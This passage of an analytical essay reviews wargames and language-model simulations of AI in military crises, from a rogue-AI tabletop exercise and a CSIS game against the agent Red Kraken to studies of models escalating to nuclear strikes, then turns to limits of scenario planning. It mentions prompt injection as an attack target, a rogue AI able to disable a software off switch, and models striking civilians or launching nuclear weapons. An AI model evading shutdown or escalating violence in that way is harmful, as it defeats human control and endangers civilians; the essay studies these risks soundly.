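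The groups were almost certain to discuss blame, because the organisers had withheld the culprit's identity and listed attribution among the decisions for the first part. The incompatibility of their responses, however, came from the participants. This result is more convincing because the same problem came up in two groups with different backgrounds. Eleven of the 12 people in the third run were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, while all 11 in the fourth were current or former government officials.

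The script also determined what would count as a mistake. The second part always reveals a rogue AI, so a committee that blames China in the first part is always wrong. If the organisers had made China responsible, a committee that waited for proof might have lost a week of preparation for war. The exercise shows why a government would want to identify an attacker quickly, but not how much evidence it should demand before acting. It also isn't evidence of how likely a rogue AI is, since the designers chose that danger because its consequences could be so large.

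The same caution applies to what participants said the United States lacked, such as a way to analyse unfamiliar AI models quickly and a way to shut down selected machines without shutting down all of them. Note-takers were looking for missing capabilities and plans, so they were bound to find some. The details are still useful. For example, participants realised that the government would need the cooperation of the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad, and that an off switch might have to be physical because an attacker could disable a software one.

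RAND has since taken the format to Europe. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. According to RAND's *“Day After” AGI Games*, the centre behind the series has run hundreds of simulations. Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends and judge which policies work best once they have enough runs of the same scenario. This would be an advance, provided the scenario stays the same. They made small changes to Robot Insurgency between its four runs, which helps the discussion but makes the runs harder to compare.

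### Congress against Red Kraken

In July 2026 CSIS gave the AI a more active role. A bipartisan group from the House committees on homeland security and on competition with the Chinese Communist Party played the American government. Red Kraken, an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played the Chinese government. In the scenario, set in summer 2027, Chinese forces have effectively cut off Taiwan and Beijing wants to delay the American response.

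Each side distributed a limited number of tokens across ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways. The other five involved AI or the data it depends on, and included sensor manipulation and "prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

The American team spread its defences, while Red Kraken concentrated on the West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. In the second move, it attacked the ports again, along with the software and IT companies that connect shippers with the military. In the third, it tried to corrupt the information that Americans used for their decisions by attacking the AI tools that forecast demand and route cargo, including the data behind them and the steps at which people approve their output.

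A list of AI accidents could easily leave out this last step, since the logistics software would be working as designed on false data. Red Kraken's ease in finding gaps is less informative, because the scoring rule favours an attacker who concentrates tokens on a few targets. Suppose that each side has 30 tokens and the attacker can see where the defender has put them. However the defender places them, the five least protected targets hold at most 15 tokens in total. The attacker can match those 15 and add three at each target with its 30 tokens, and so take half the targets even against a perfect defence.

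CSIS concludes that the game demonstrated how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing, and it recommends that Congress fund more such games. But one game with no Chinese players for comparison can't show that the imitation was accurate, though it can show that the agent was a challenging opponent and adapted to the American moves, which may be enough for training.

### Where the games agree

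Players respond strongly to what they believe about the other side. This pattern has the broadest support, appearing in three games with different designs and different research teams. In the naval game, the recommendations changed with China's behaviour but not with the weapon's accuracy. In the CSIS game, players who were uncertain about the rival's AI struck harder. In Robot Insurgency, whether players confronted China or cooperated with it depended on who had launched the attack.

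However, all three teams made the other side's behaviour or identity prominent in their scripts. The naval game illustrated China's posture with a secret speech and a claim over Taiwan's airspace, but covered the weapon's accuracy in one line of a briefing. A fairer comparison would make the machine's flaws just as vivid, for instance by letting players watch the system mistake a ferry for a warship before they decide whether to let it fire.

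Two games support the idea that using autonomy sends a signal to a rival. RAND's players used it to show resolve, while the players in Keating's game avoided it, apparently because it would look like a provocation. Both choices rest on the same belief about how a rival would see autonomy. The evidence from Keating's game is weaker because it is mainly one participant's impression.

The groups in Keating's session refused to let a machine fire by itself, but they all played the same scenario. Players chose stronger conventional strikes against a rival with unknown AI capabilities only in the CSIS experiment.

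Inadvertent escalation caused by machine speed is one of the dangers experts mention most often, and the evidence for it in these exercises comes from RAND's 2020 game. The later games do not contradict that evidence, because they could hardly have detected such escalation. Their players had time to discuss each decision, and in most of them the organisers had fixed the main events beforehand, so no machine could react to a player's move and set off another machine. Red Kraken did react to players' decisions, but people had made those decisions at their own pace.

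None of the five exercises gave its players an AI adviser whose recommendations they could follow or reject, so the games have not yet tested the kind of error behind the false report about the Chinese ship. The players also came mostly from American national security circles. When a game included China as a player, a specialist based in Washington, a scriptwriter or a piece of software filled the role. Chinese generals might not see an American ship on automatic fire as a threat in the way these players expected, and they might not insist on a human in the loop themselves.

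## What do simulations played by language models add?

A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can play a wargame hundreds of times in a few hours. Researchers use these models as players for several reasons. Some want to study the models themselves, because armed forces have begun to take advice from them. Others need a substitute for people they cannot recruit, such as Chinese generals. Still others hope that running many games will reveal crisis paths that a few human games would miss.

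A result can be useful for one of these purposes but not for another. If a model uses nuclear weapons in most of its games, an officer who plans to consult that model has good reason to worry. But the result does not show that a human government would do the same, or that the games covered every way the crisis could go.

### Kenneth Payne's nuclear tournament

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, from February 2026, set three models against one another: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the models led two invented nuclear powers that loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has better technology and more warheads, and the other has a much larger army.

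Every turn has three steps. In the reflection step, a model assesses the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own skill at forecasting. It then forecasts the opponent's next move and states its confidence. Finally, it announces an intention and chooses an action. Each step receives the text of the earlier ones. Payne can therefore compare what a model expected with what it did, but the order of the steps does not prove that the reasoning caused the choice.

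The actions come from a ladder of 30 options. Eight are concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender, and one returns all forces to their starting positions. Eleven apply diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure. The other ten are nuclear, ranging from an announcement that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw only the descriptions of the options, not the scores from −95 to 1,000 that the software used.

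At least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and both did in 95 percent of them. In 95 percent of games, at least one side reached the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use, and in 76 percent at least one reached the level of threats against cities. The models differed considerably:

| Model (14 games each) | Reached the tactical level | Reached the level of threats against cities | Reached all-out nuclear war |
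|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Twice, by accident |

The figures for tactical use include every action with a score of 450 or more, and two of these are threats to destroy cities, not attacks. A model could be counted without setting off a weapon, so 95 percent is best read as an upper limit.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model chose was a return to starting positions, in 45 decisions (6.9 percent). Nuclear escalation seldom made an opponent back down. After an action at the tactical level or above, the other side lowered its own level of escalation on the next turn in only 14 or 18 percent of cases (Payne gives both figures).

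The two accidents come from a rule of the simulation. Any nuclear action has a 5 to 15 percent chance of escalating one to three steps beyond what the player chose, and only that player learns that it was a mistake. In one game, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the rule turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Anyone who counted all-out attacks without reading the log would count three deliberate ones instead of one.

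The escalation may come partly from the game, which rewards it. The side that picks the more forceful action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points wins. A concession loses territory and gets nothing in return, because the rules don't let the two sides bargain. The scenario texts given to the players also encourage escalation. In one, failure to strike first means "certain destruction", and in others, weakness will make allies defect or invite challenges around the world. So it isn't very surprising that the models didn't use the concessions. GPT-5.2's restraint in some games is harder to explain, because it persisted even though the rules penalized it.

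That restraint disappeared in games with a deadline, or fixed last turn. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in all eight of these games, but in only one of its six open-ended games. Against the other two models, it lost all four open-ended games and won six of the eight with deadlines. Payne suggests that safety training gave the model a high threshold for escalation that time pressure can overcome, and concludes that evaluators should test models under different time limits. The advice is sensible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the deadline because the scenarios also differed. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts of power, while the deadline games included a feared first strike and a plot to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges this problem in a footnote. A cleaner test would use the same scenario with and without a deadline.

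### How much depends on the instructions

In an earlier study from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models play eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. According to Elbaum and Panter's summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models were prone to sudden escalation, occasionally to nuclear use. The most aggressive was GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. The others were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, all now several generations old.

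Elbaum and Panter then repeated part of that experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B, to test how easily a user could make it less escalatory. They ran each version ten times. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, cut the average escalation score by up to 48 percent. Asking the model to write down thoughts on de-escalation before acting cut it by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear actions. Giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 percent.

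They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But if, as they found, adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 can halve escalation, a careless sentence might raise it just as easily. They also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals, and a government that cares about its goals may not keep the calming words.

In a simulation described in their September 2026 essay for War on the Rocks, League and Dawson had language models play Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a bitter border dispute, and let each side set its own agenda. The countries carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The designers then gave Red additional tactical nuclear weapons, and the countries again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The models used nuclear weapons only when the designers told Red to resolve the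 dispute on its own terms.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also differs from Payne's in at least two ways, since it began without assigned goals and let players describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They admit that they do not know which difference mattered. Still, their nuclear game differed from their peaceful ones by an instruction that a real government might plausibly give an AI planning tool.

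The language of the instructions can change a model's decision. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to choose one move for Alpha, a country with nuclear weapons whose opponent has none and cannot retaliate. The prompt presents the decision as part of an academic game and says that Alpha's leaders expect to win. When Alpha was already far ahead and had no need to strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 percent of runs in English, 13 percent in Japanese, and all runs in French and Portuguese. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in at least two-thirds of runs in every language.

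Touchent also kept the prompt in English and told Sonnet which language to reason in. Sonnet launched in 37 percent of runs when told to reason in Japanese and in 93 percent when told to reason in English. The English figure is more than twice the rate without the instruction. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, which is too few to estimate the rates precisely but enough to establish gaps this large. The effect of the English instruction is the most troubling result for anyone who wants to use a model as an adviser, because the instruction contains no information about the crisis and few officers would think to test whether it affects nuclear strikes.

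### Newer models and one model in several tests

The largest recent test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which gave 151 short scenarios to eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and several Chinese systems. In 76 of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state must choose among not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers.

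Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers about escalation, and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. The models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 31 percent of answers on behalf of North Korea, compared with 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because the countries have different nuclear policies and the models sometimes cited those policies.

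The five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43 percent of the time, and in 24 percent of cases they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An official who asks once sees only one of those answers, and an average wouldn't show that the next answer might have recommended the opposite.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, and its record shows how little a single percentage reveals about a model:

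| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Arms and Influence*, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | Tactical nuclear level in 1 of 6 games |
| *AI Arms and Influence*, deadline | Lead a country for up to 12 to 20 turns | Tactical nuclear level in 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent | Choose one move against an enemy that cannot retaliate | Nuclear launch in 93 to 100 percent of runs |
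| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Nuclear use in under 2 percent of answers |

Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Players have many chances to use a nuclear weapon in a game, but only one when they answer a questionnaire item. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 percent, of games. A model can therefore look restrained in a questionnaire and dangerous in a tournament without behaving any differently. But 47 percent is still far below the 95 percent seen in Payne's games, and most of the remaining gap probably comes from the rules, the opponents and the way each crisis unfolds.

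Models still behave differently when given the same task. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three attacked civilian targets, but Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. Drinkall argues that an armed force choosing a model is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

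The findings are a reason for officials to test these systems before using them, not a forecast of what will happen. The newest models in the studies, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, already have successors. A ministry would also give its model instructions, documents and tools that none of the experiments included. Jensen and colleagues recommend evaluating the complete system as people will use it. The ministry would have to repeat the evaluation after every update and should ask each question many times.

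### Can a model stand in for people?

Researchers can study a model's behavior without human players, but to use the model in place of people they need evidence that people would behave similarly, and very few experiments provide any. The most direct comparison comes from Lamparth and colleagues, who gave the naval crisis near Taiwan to three OpenAI models as well as to their 48 teams of experts. In each simulated game, one model wrote the whole conversation of a six-person team and then its decisions. The researchers ran 80 of these games for each version of the set-up.

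The models broadly behaved like the experts. All of them responded to the change in China's posture, for example, as the human teams had done. Their individual actions matched less well. The researchers could not detect a difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The more capable models were therefore no closer to human behaviour on this measure, and there's no reason to assume that later ones will automatically get closer.

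The conversations were worse, because the simulated advisers made short statements and almost never disagreed. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony", and instructing the advisers to argue more did not help. In another test, the researchers described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, and then every member as an aggressive sociopath, but the teams' decisions did not differ significantly. This is a serious defect in a substitute for human players, because organisers invite both a diplomat and an admiral expecting them to see a crisis differently. A model whose decisions barely change with the descriptions of its players can't show what that disagreement would produce.

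These models are old, and Lamparth and colleagues expect newer ones to produce better dialogue. Jensen and colleagues tested newer models but collected no human answers for comparison, so their study can't show whether the gap between models and humans has narrowed.

A stand-in for an adversary, such as Red Kraken, is even harder to check. In the Arctic game that the National Security Institute held for NATO, ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board it, the model responded with armed coast guard ships, a protest at the United Nations, a ban on Arctic oil exports, staged video footage and deniable underwater operations. The attachés disagreed about whether to press on or hold back.

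The participants and outside Russia specialists found much of this recognisable, especially the preference for pressure short of open war. But the specialists also thought the model was too rational. It never made a nuclear threat, acted out of wounded pride or did anything wildly disproportionate. The institute attributes part of this caution to the instructions it gave the model, which penalised escalation. The instructions also described Russia as a set of institutions and said little about how Vladimir Putin takes risks.

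In Payne's tournament, by contrast, nuclear signals appeared in every game. A reader of only one of the two studies might conclude that language models are reckless, or that they are timid, when in each case the designers had rewarded the behaviour they got. The Arctic game was still a good exercise for the attachés, who had to deal with specific and unwelcome surprises. But it can be no better as evidence about Russia than the theory of Russia that its designers wrote into the prompt. The institute proposes adding triggers such as humiliation, which would make the model more volatile, but someone would still have to decide how volatile a real Russian government is.

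### A dispute over what the games show

Panda and Reddie consider it a "category error" to treat a game between language models as a wargame, because they see wargames as a way to study human judgement under pressure. They argue that a game without people produces data about language models, which may be useful to the companies that train them but reveals little about how a human-controlled nuclear crisis would unfold. They still see a place for AI in building and running games for human players.

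League and Dawson also accept that games played only by models reveal much more about the models than about how people would fight, but they object to the definition. They expect teams of people and machines to make many future decisions, so they want wargames to study decision-makers of any kind. NATO has started to examine such teams. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes an experiment that November that tested whether people and language models could work together in military wargaming.

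Why the models escalate matters more than whether a game between them should be called a wargame, because the answer determines what a government should do about it. Panda and Reddie point to the training text. They argue that strategists have written much more about threats, commitment and resolve than about how to calm or end a war, so models learn the language of escalation more thoroughly. League and Dawson propose that the game's objectives are responsible. If so, a ministry could solve much of the problem by rewriting its instructions, whereas it may need a different model if Panda and Reddie are right.

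The evidence suggests that objectives explain only part of the models' behavior. They clearly matter, since League and Dawson's models turned to nuclear weapons after one instruction and the Arctic model stayed cautious under a penalty. But they can't explain why models with identical instructions behaved so differently in Payne's tournament and Drinkall's simulations, or why Sonnet launched less often in Japanese. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and suggesting a nuclear strike, the rate of nuclear threats and use rose significantly in only three of eight models, by about 8 percentage points at most. Training may well determine how a model interprets an order to win.

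An experiment could separate the explanations better than further argument. Researchers could run League and Dawson's border dispute with and without the order to prevail, in each case with either a menu of actions or free-form moves. Several models should play each of the four versions many times. Human teams should play them too, because people also fight harder when ordered to win, and without that comparison researchers can't tell how much of the escalation is peculiar to machines.

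### Does scale cure incompleteness?

Language models might let analysts search many crisis paths with little effort, even if the models do not behave exactly like people. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by the doctoral researcher Leo Keay, argues that such simulations are meant to map the possible paths of a war, not to predict which one it will take. Keay imagines AI analysts examining millions of scenarios, compared with the handful that human staffs can manage.

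More runs reduce random error. Suppose a model orders a blockade in half of its games. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the model's true rate, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n) for n independent runs. This is about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 runs and 0.05 percentage points for a million.

If real governments in the same position would order the blockade only 20 percent of the time, the model's rate is 30 points too high, and it will still be too high after a million runs. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher weighing a steak with a thumb on the scale. Weighing the same steak a hundred times gives a precise answer that is too heavy. Only a comparison with something outside the model can reveal the error.

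One suggestion is to vary the models, the companies and the instructions. This helps to the extent that different models make different mistakes, but companies train their models on much of the same text. If eight models err by similar amounts and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging them multiplies the typical error of a single model by √(0.5 + 0.5/8), or 0.75. The seven additional models therefore remove only a quarter of the error, and an unlimited number would remove only about 29 percent.

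A large number of answers can also make a study seem to cover more situations than it does. The 380,000 answers that Jensen and colleagues collected concern only 76 escalation scenarios and 75 others, all written by the same two experts. The researchers allow for this by treating the scenario, not the answer, as the unit of analysis. If they asked every question a thousand times instead of five, they would learn more about these scenarios but nothing about others.

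The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, has gone furthest in drawing policy conclusions from repeated runs. In October 2025 it held Azure Dragon, a tabletop exercise in which 15 people played out a nuclear conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan. Keay and Peters (2026), in *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, then gave data from the exercise to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and had it control both countries. They ran each version of the war 100 times, randomly varying assumptions such as the unity of the alliances and each side's appetite for risk.

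In the basic version, China won 32 percent of the wars and the United States won 21 percent. With more American nuclear weapons in the region, China won 19 percent and the United States won 35 percent. Keay and Peters recommend building up those weapons. They also write that nuclear first use may be "the only viable option" to make up for weak conventional forces in a war with China.

Chance could easily explain one of the results they rely on. They report that the additional weapons deterred Chinese nuclear use, because China struck first in about 10 percent of runs instead of 15, but with 100 runs in each version, the standard error of that difference is about 4.7 points. More runs would settle whether GPT-5.1 really behaves differently in the two versions. The change in American victories, from 21 to 35 percent, is harder to attribute to chance.

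But no number of runs would show that Beijing would behave like GPT-5.1. Keay and Peters also gave the model their own theoretical framework, in which a limited nuclear war can settle into a fragile balance, and the simulations produced wars that did so. Keay's essay for RUSI cites tabletop exercises as confirmation that nuclear use becomes most likely when a country faces conventional defeat. If a model has been given material from such an exercise, its agreement with that exercise is not independent confirmation. A single model also writes both countries' moves, so neither side can surprise the other with an idea the model would not have had.

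Models can still help search for possibilities, even if their rates are inaccurate, as long as a person judges whether each new path makes sense. They can play far more games than human exercises ever will, which makes rare paths more likely to appear. A path that a model takes on average once in 1,000 games has only a 1 percent chance of appearing in ten games, but a 63 percent chance in 1,000 and a 95 percent chance in 3,000.

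Running more games, however, cannot reveal a path that the model never takes. If the Arctic game's instructions and model exclude a Russian nuclear threat, none of 1,000 repetitions will include one. Payne's models had the opposite gap, never choosing a concession in more than 600 decisions although the option was always available. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended through concessions: the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, while the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. A search that used Payne's models and rules could explore thousands of routes to nuclear war and still miss a settlement like this one.

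## Why can no set of scenarios be complete?

The models in Payne's games never tried a concession, as anyone who reads the menu can see. Most gaps in a set of scenarios are harder to spot. A possible future can be missing because nobody has played it, planners have rejected it, or nobody has imagined it.

Unplayed futures are the simplest case. The organisers accept that these futures could happen but lack the time or money to run them. For example, a single run of the border game leaves other paths unplayed.

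Planners reject some futures that come up in meetings because they seem too far-fetched. In his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor, the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling writes that planners "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable", in a passage reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018). A possibility they have not thought through looks strange and therefore unlikely, so they never think it through. Schelling grants that the Japanese attack was a long shot. But war with the United States was also a long shot for Japan, and once Japan had decided on war, the attack hardly looked reckless. By asking how likely an attack would be if war came, planners can keep a future under consideration that they would otherwise dismiss.

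The fundamental problem is futures that nobody has imagined. Planners can't schedule them for next year or reconsider them, because nobody has described them. Nobody can give a current example either, because they would have to imagine it first.

### Schelling's impossibility theorem

Schelling's best-known statement of the problem comes from "The Role of War Games and Exercises", a chapter in the 1987 book *Managing Nuclear Operations*. The blog Conversable Economist (2020) reprints the passage. Schelling writes that a person cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him", however rigorous the analysis or heroic the imagination. He calls this an impossibility theorem. Anything the person puts on the list has already occurred to him, so it doesn't belong there.

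Schelling's argument shows that the people who write a set of crisis scenarios cannot know that it is complete. It does not show that every set has gaps. A list of every possible game of noughts and crosses can be proved complete because the rules determine what can happen, but international crises have no such rules. A list of crises might include everything by luck, but its writers could not check, because they would have to compare the list with the items missing from it. Estimating how much a real set leaves out requires evidence.

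Schelling used the theorem to defend games, because other players can provide insights that one person's analysis cannot reach, even in principle. Something that would never occur to one person may occur to another, and an opponent has a reason to look for it. Games also motivate people and let them try policies they would not yet propose seriously, but he did not think these advantages produced insights that analysis could not, in principle, reach.

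Conversable Economist adds that a structured economic model can have a similar effect, because writing down the assumptions makes analysts consider possibilities they would otherwise have missed. A grid of two uncertainties, like the one behind IST's four worlds, can likewise produce a combination that nobody had in mind. But the grid can combine only the uncertainties that someone chose, and an opponent can introduce a new one.

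In an interview with the American broadcaster WGBH, Schelling recalled a game from the early 1960s in which this worked well. American, British, French and German players were testing a procedure that divided a crisis into stages and fixed in advance what the allies would do in each. After two and a half days, everyone agreed that its main effect was to make them argue about which stage they were in instead of what to do next, using the same arguments. A single planner could have predicted this, but it is easier to discover when several governments want different answers.

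Schelling's games also show that opponents may not escalate, even when the designers expect or encourage it. The control team often gave both sides false information to provoke more aggressive moves, but this rarely worked. The designers of the first game he joined expected the war to turn nuclear quickly, so they meant to study decisions at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers, but hardly anything happened there in game after game.

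Schelling gives two reasons. Senior American officials were unwilling, even in play, to do anything they would consider reckless in real life, and they expected the Soviets to be similarly careful. He hoped this meant that real escalation is hard to start. But the people playing the Soviet side also came from the American government, or occasionally from allied governments. Their caution is good evidence about the officials who played, but much weaker evidence about Soviet leaders. An opponent with the same training and assumptions as the other players will probably share many of their blind spots.

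### Small worlds

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a similar difficulty. Its standard form owes much to *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), by the statistician Leonard Savage. In it, a decision-maker lists every state the world might be in, gives each a probability, and works out what each action would lead to in each state. They then choose the action with the best average result, weighted by those probabilities.

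Savage compared this approach to the proverb "Look before you leap" and its rival to "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". His son quotes the passage in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), an essay defending the approach. A "small world" is one in which it is always feasible to look before leaping. According to Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside small worlds. A real border is a large world, but the border game is a small one because its table contains every path the players can take.

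Learning is straightforward in a small world. If four states each have a probability of 25 percent and the decision-maker learns that two of them are false, the other two rise to 50 percent each. This method cannot add a state that was not on the original list. Giving unknown states a probability of zero in advance would not help, because updating multiplies the starting probability, and zero multiplied by anything is zero.

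Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, argued that the standard model cannot represent a person with a blind spot. Suppose a planner is unaware of some possibility, for example that two countries' warning systems might start reacting to each other. Nobody can know that they are unaware of a particular possibility, because knowing it would mean having it in mind. So in every state of the world, the planner does not know about this blind spot.

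The standard model also assumes that people know whatever is true in every state, so the planner must know that they do not know about the blind spot. But someone who is unaware of a possibility is also unaware of being unaware of it, and someone who is unaware of something does not know that they do not know it. The planner therefore both knows and does not know the same fact. The model can avoid this contradiction only if the planner is never unaware of anything.

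*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) argues that the theorem does not establish this conclusion. The paper distinguishes three notions of awareness and finds that standard models may be inadequate for one of them but can represent the other two. If this is right, theorists can describe a planner's blind spots with simpler mathematics than many economists believed. This would not help the planner, because describing a blind spot from outside adds nothing to the planner's own list.

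### What a discovery does to the old probabilities

When people notice a new possibility, they have to decide how to adjust their old estimates. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes giving the new possibility some share of the total probability and keeping the probabilities of the old possibilities in the same ratio to one another.

Suppose an intelligence officer sees unmarked drones flying towards a disputed island, and nobody answers radio calls. The officer considers two explanations, that a rival country is attacking (75 percent) or that it is holding an exercise (25 percent). A colleague then points out that the drones could belong to a third country, and the officer gives this a probability of 20 percent. That leaves 80 percent for the first two explanations. The probability of an attack falls to 0.8 × 75 = 60 percent and that of an exercise to 0.8 × 25 = 20 percent,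 so an attack is still three times as likely as an exercise.

The rule applies to competing explanations, not to an explanation and its denial. The probability that the rival is *not* attacking rose from 25 to 40 percent, so its ratio to A changed. That ratio had to change for C to receive any probability. The rule also doesn't determine how much C should get, so the officer has to supply the 20 percent.

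The rule seems right in this case, because the existence of a third country's drones has no bearing on whether the rival would be attacking or exercising. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, object that other discoveries do affect such comparisons. In one example, your partner says she will be working late, but you see her enter your best friend's house that evening and conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. You had not thought of this, and it makes an affair less likely compared with an innocent friendship.

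The officer's estimate could change similarly. Suppose the officer thought an attack three times as likely as an exercise only because of the radio silence. The officer then realises that drones on exercise may run software that never answers radio calls. If silence is equally likely in both cases, it is no longer evidence of an attack, and the officer should consider the two explanations equally probable.

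| Explanation | At first | After noticing the third country | After also noticing the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the rival is attacking | 75% | 60% | 40% |
| B: the rival is exercising | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| C: a third country's drones | Not considered | 20% | 20% |

A defender of the rule can answer that the officer first noticed a possibility, which left the ratio unchanged, and then learned something from it, which changed the ratio. Steele and Stefánsson find this division artificial because no new evidence arrived between the two steps. They accept the rule when the discovery is irrelevant to how the old possibilities compare.

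Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates two stages, but differently. A person first revises the set of possibilities and then extends their beliefs to it. Roussos argues that theorists need an account of the first stage before they can state a rule for the second. Karni has also changed the theory, with Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allowing a discovery to rule out an old possibility completely. In that case, the ratio of its probability to those of the other possibilities is not preserved.

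The dispute matters to anyone who ranks dangers, because Steele and Stefánsson's examples show that a missing possibility can change the order of the possibilities already on the list, as well as take a share of the probability. A government choosing which of two known dangers to deal with first therefore can't safely ignore what is missing from its list. It could if discoveries never changed the old ratios, because the more likely danger would then stay the more likely one.

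### What is different about military AI

Any list of future crises faces these problems, but military AI has features that make gaps more likely.

Military AI systems change after a scenario is written. A targeting program may get new software, new training data or a new theatre of war during the months a team spends preparing an exercise about it. Even unchanged software can behave differently in a new place. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The American think tank CNAS (2024) recommends continual testing of military AI, including in unusual and changing conditions. A scenario based on a test result can become outdated when the result does.

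Secrecy produces another kind of gap, in which somebody could describe the missing future but is not allowed to. A foreign official writing a scenario may be unable to imagine a capability that the engineers who built it know well. In reply to Sisson, Kahl warns that the transparency needed to build confidence could expose vulnerabilities, or seem to, and raise fears of espionage. The two governments therefore have good reasons to keep some of the most relevant facts out of a joint exercise. An exercise within one government can also miss relevant facts, when its organisers lack clearance for a program that would change the outcome.

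Rival systems can also interact in ways that neither side designed. Suppose each country's software sets its alert level one step above the level it detects on the other side. If one country is at level 1, the other moves to 2, the first responds with 3, and after four moves one side has reached level 5. Each program works as intended, and a laboratory test of either one against an opponent that stays at level 1 would show it settling at level 2.

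Nobody has access to both sides' systems, and testing the combinations would be difficult even for an organisation that did. If each country has 20 systems that could meet the other's, there are 20 × 20 = 400 pairs. If three versions of each are in service, there are 60 × 60 = 3,600. Most pairs may be harmless, but an analyst who studies only one country's systems cannot tell which are harmful. Sun argues more broadly that crises seldom begin with a single state's action or machine's failure, and more often arise from the intended and unintended behaviour of several parties.

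Finally, publishing a scenario can change what adversaries do. An attacker who learns that a government has rehearsed an attack on its ports may choose the railways instead, which makes the published scenario less likely and some unpublished one more likely. This follows from ordinary strategy, though a documented case involving military AI would make it more convincing. It also applies only to deliberate acts. Floods and sensor faults do not respond to published scenarios, so scenarios about accidents can be published at less risk.

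### Can broad categories cover everything?

A strong reply to the argument so far is that nobody needs to list every path, because a few broad categories can cover them all. For example, AI either contributes to a crisis or it does not. Planners can also complete any list by adding "something not on the list", which philosophers call a catch-all.

Broad categories can still leave cases out. The two alert systems that drive each other to higher alert levels, for example, do not fit easily into any of Sisson's seven broad sources of crisis, because neither model has made an error, no signal was distorted, and nobody has yet disrupted or destroyed anything. A set of categories is guaranteed to cover every case only if one of them includes whatever the others leave out.

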